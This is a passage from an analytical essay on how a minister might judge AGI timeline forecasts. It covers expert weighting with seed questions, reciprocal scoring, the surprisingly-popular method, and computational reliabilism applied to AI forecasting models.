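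This is a good answer to Clemen's test, but it doesn't remove all doubt. In the study Colson and Cooke label San Diego, weighting beat the simple average on the questions used to set the weights but did worse on new questions, however many seed questions they used. An analyst who looked only at the first comparison would have chosen the wrong method.

Much of the benefit may come from asking for ranges. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared several ways of reaching a single best estimate. Combining experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median improved on combining only their median estimates by 46%. Weighting the experts by performance instead raised the improvement to 65%.

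*Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) found that experts' single-number forecasts have so many extreme errors that averaging more of them may not bring the result closer to the truth. This matters for AI surveys that ask only for a date. If 99 experts expect AGI in 2036 and one expects it in the year 5000, the average is about 2066. A median would avoid this problem but still hide how uncertain each expert was.

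### Seed questions for AI

A seed question is useful only if answering it well takes the same knowledge and judgement as answering the main question. Asking AI researchers how many authors a famous paper had would only test their memory. A better question would describe a model that a company has trained but not released, and ask what share of a law firm's routine work it can finish without correction. The company could measure the answer, but outsiders would not know it. To estimate it, they would have to judge how benchmark scores translate into useful work, which the date of AGI largely depends on.

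The questions should also depend on different events. If one new model raises the scores on ten benchmarks, ten seed questions about those benchmarks provide little more evidence than one, and experts who happened to expect fast progress would get nearly all the weight. Ten questions about employment and GDP would give more weight to experts who expect little to change. The minister would need both kinds, and should choose the questions before seeing which experts score well on them.

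Long-range seed questions are harder to find because experts already know how the last ten years of AI turned out. An analyst could show them ten years of data on an obscure technology, with its name removed, and ask for the value ten years later. This would test how well they judge long trends, but not their knowledge of AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that could serve as seed questions. But weighting participants by their accuracy on these would hardly change the group's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, because participants' accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimates of that probability. The institute plans to use the tournament's questions about 2030 to test whether people who forecast well over a short period also do well five to eight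 years ahead. Until then, the minister can't know how well a good score on near-term seed questions predicts accuracy even on medium-range forecasts.

Weighting also can't correct a mistake that every expert makes. Nane and Cooke examined a 2018 study in which 20 experts on ice sheets answered 16 seed questions. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true answers fell in the experts' distributions, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. On two of the questions, the truth lay at about the 94th percentile on average, so nearly everyone had guessed too low. If AI experts' forecasts about AGI are all too low, or all too high, even the best-weighted panel will be wrong in the same direction.

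### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Seed questions show which forecasters deserve attention, but they don't reward anyone for working hard on the main question. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward that effort when the outcome will arrive too late or never. The method divides skilled forecasters into two teams that cannot communicate and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

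Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers can encourage research, although it seems at first to reward conformity. Suppose three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. If they know that one of them always researches a question thoroughly, the other two can match that person's answer only by doing the research as well. Without that knowledge, all three could say zero without doing any research, and none of them would gain by changing their answer.

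Karger and colleagues back this up with a model in which each forecaster *i* studies the question and reaches an estimate *xᵢ*. A slightly extended version shows where the method can fail:

*xᵢ* = *θ* + *b* + *eᵢ*

Here *θ* is the truth, *eᵢ* is the forecaster's own error, and *b* is an error that everyone shares. Karger and colleagues assume that *b* is zero. Then *xᵢ* is the forecaster's best estimate of both the truth and the other team's median, so reporting it honestly is their best strategy. More work makes *eᵢ* smaller, and the medians of two large teams both approach *θ*.

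If *b* is not zero, the forecasters still do best by reporting *xᵢ*, and more work still brings the teams closer together. But both medians approach *θ* + *b*, so the teams can agree almost perfectly, and everyone can collect the full bonus, without reducing the shared error.

Reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting superforecasters' answers, could discourage anyone who notices an error in those answers from correcting it. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought an AI was very unlikely to win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. Under reciprocal scoring, a participant who privately gave it a 50% chance, but knew what superforecasters tend to believe, would have scored best by answering about 2%.

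Private information causes a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an obscure report gains nothing from using it if the other team has not seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will usually find the same evidence. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument is weaker for AI, because some of the best evidence is confidential. An AI company's employee would have to ignore what they knew, because the other team could not find it through research.

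In one of two tests, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants in June 2021 about ten outcomes at the end of that month, such as the price of oil and the number of Covid cases in India. They randomly assigned people to compete for a prize for accuracy, compete for a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters, or enter a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. On a standardised error score, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group on a second measure, which also scored people's ranges.

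Reciprocal scoring made people nearly as careful as ordinary scoring did. But the superforecasters on the panel were the most accurate group, with a median of −0.87, so predicting their forecasts was a good way to predict actual outcomes. This might not be true of a panel forecasting AGI.

The second test used two teams of about a dozen people who had excelled in earlier forecasting exercises. In August 2020 they estimated how many American deaths from Covid each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Nobody can check the ranking directly, because the policies were hypothetical. Later studies of similar policies were consistent with parts of it, such as the small effect of banning only large gatherings. The forecasters ranked a stay-at-home order as the best single policy, but the studies found weaker evidence for such orders.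 However, the order in the exercise was stricter than most real ones.

The forecasters also predicted total deaths, which could be checked. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000. The actual number was nearly 379,000, close to their 75th percentile, so the error was moderate. The error for 2021 was large. They expected about 110,000 deaths, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September. A forecaster who matched the other team's median would still have earned the full bonus on both questions.

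Other techniques try to draw on knowledge that most people lack. One, by the economist Dražen Prelec and colleagues, asks each person for an answer and for a guess at how many others will agree. Suppose 60% of people answer "yes" to a factual question, but on average people expected 75% to. "No" is more popular than expected, so the method picks "no". The idea is that people who know the right answer often know it is unpopular, while those who are wrong assume that everyone agrees with them. This can correct a common mistake if an informed minority exists, but it is much less clear that such a minority exists for the date of AGI.

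In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range risks as a supplement to scoring against outcomes. An organiser could combine the two for AI by mixing questions about 2036 with AI questions that resolve within a year, and scoring all of them reciprocally. The questions that resolve would give an estimate of *b*, the shared error. If both teams' forecasts on those questions turned out to be far too low, the minister would know not to be reassured by their agreement about 2036.

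### Trusting a calculation nobody can follow

Many forecasts now come from computer models with too many steps for anyone to check. In 2018, the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a version of process reliabilism for such models, called computational reliabilism. It holds that people can be justified in believing a model's output without following the calculation, as long as the process is reliable and they can give reasons for thinking so. Durán and Formanek listed four sources of such reasons: checks of the program and its results, tests of how much the results change under different assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

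In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán later sorted the indicators into three groups. They cover technical quality (such as whether the program has passed its tests), how well the model fits with established science, and whether its results have survived debate among researchers.

Durán uses a program from 2016 to show why technical quality is not enough. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it on about 1,850 identity photos, and it told convicted or wanted criminals from other people with a score of about 95%. It also passed a sensible check, since its success fell to chance when they assigned the labels at random. But no accepted theory links crime to the shape of a face. Durán concludes that the result gives nobody a reason to believe a particular person is a criminal.

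The indicators can also hold in one place and fail in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Durán warns against carrying a validation technique from one discipline to another without first discussing whether it suits the new task. The economist's use of tests on solar panels would need the same discussion.

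The table applies the main indicators to AI forecasting models.

| Indicator | How far current AI forecasting models meet it |
|---|---|
| The program does what its makers intended | Partly. The *AI 2027* team shared a graph that did not match its model's output. |
| Its results match observations | Weakly. Trends have predicted AI performance for a year or two, but the AI Futures team's model did not expect the research speed-up that METR estimated. |
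| Reasonable changes leave the results much the same | Mixed. METR's doubling time is stable when human task times vary, but dates for AGI move by years when forecasters change their judgements. |
| It has a history of success | Not for AGI. |
| It fits with established science | Partly. Scaling laws are well supported, but there is no settled theory of how much AI speeds up AI research. |
| It has survived expert debate | Partly. Critics have examined the models in public and the makers have revised them, but experts still disagree widely. |

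The models do best where forecasters extend a measured trend and worst where they predict how AI will change its own development. The table can show the minister which part of a forecast has the least support, but it can't give an overall grade because Durán doesn't explain how to weigh the indicators when they conflict.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that the reliability of a belief based on a computation depends on the person interpreting the output as well as on the computation itself. In their example, a rescue robot's screen might display "door, 100%". An engineer who knows the system's limits will treat this with caution, while a new user may take it as certain. In AI forecasting, a minister who reads "median 2036" as "AGI will arrive in 2036" has formed a bad belief, even if the model is good.

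They also argue that the success rate people should demand depends on what is at stake. A rate that is good enough for choosing a film would be far too low for finding radioactive material. The minister should therefore demand a higher success rate from the economist's method when more is at stake, even though the stakes don't change how often the method is right. Philosophers dispute whether the stakes can affect what counts as knowledge, but the minister can decide whether to rely on the method without settling that.

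Finally, they argue that most people can't assess the indicators themselves and need independent certifiers. A certifier would receive a description of the model's main parts, the designers' choices and the problems they expect, and would check both how the program runs and how people use the results. AI forecasting has no such certifiers. METR measures what AI systems can do, but it does not certify other people's forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues found that nobody had systematically tried to reproduce the influential timeline models. A certifier could start by trying to reproduce them, which mostly requires time and access to the models. Checking the estimates of how much AI speeds up research would be harder, because the companies hold the evidence and have published little of it.
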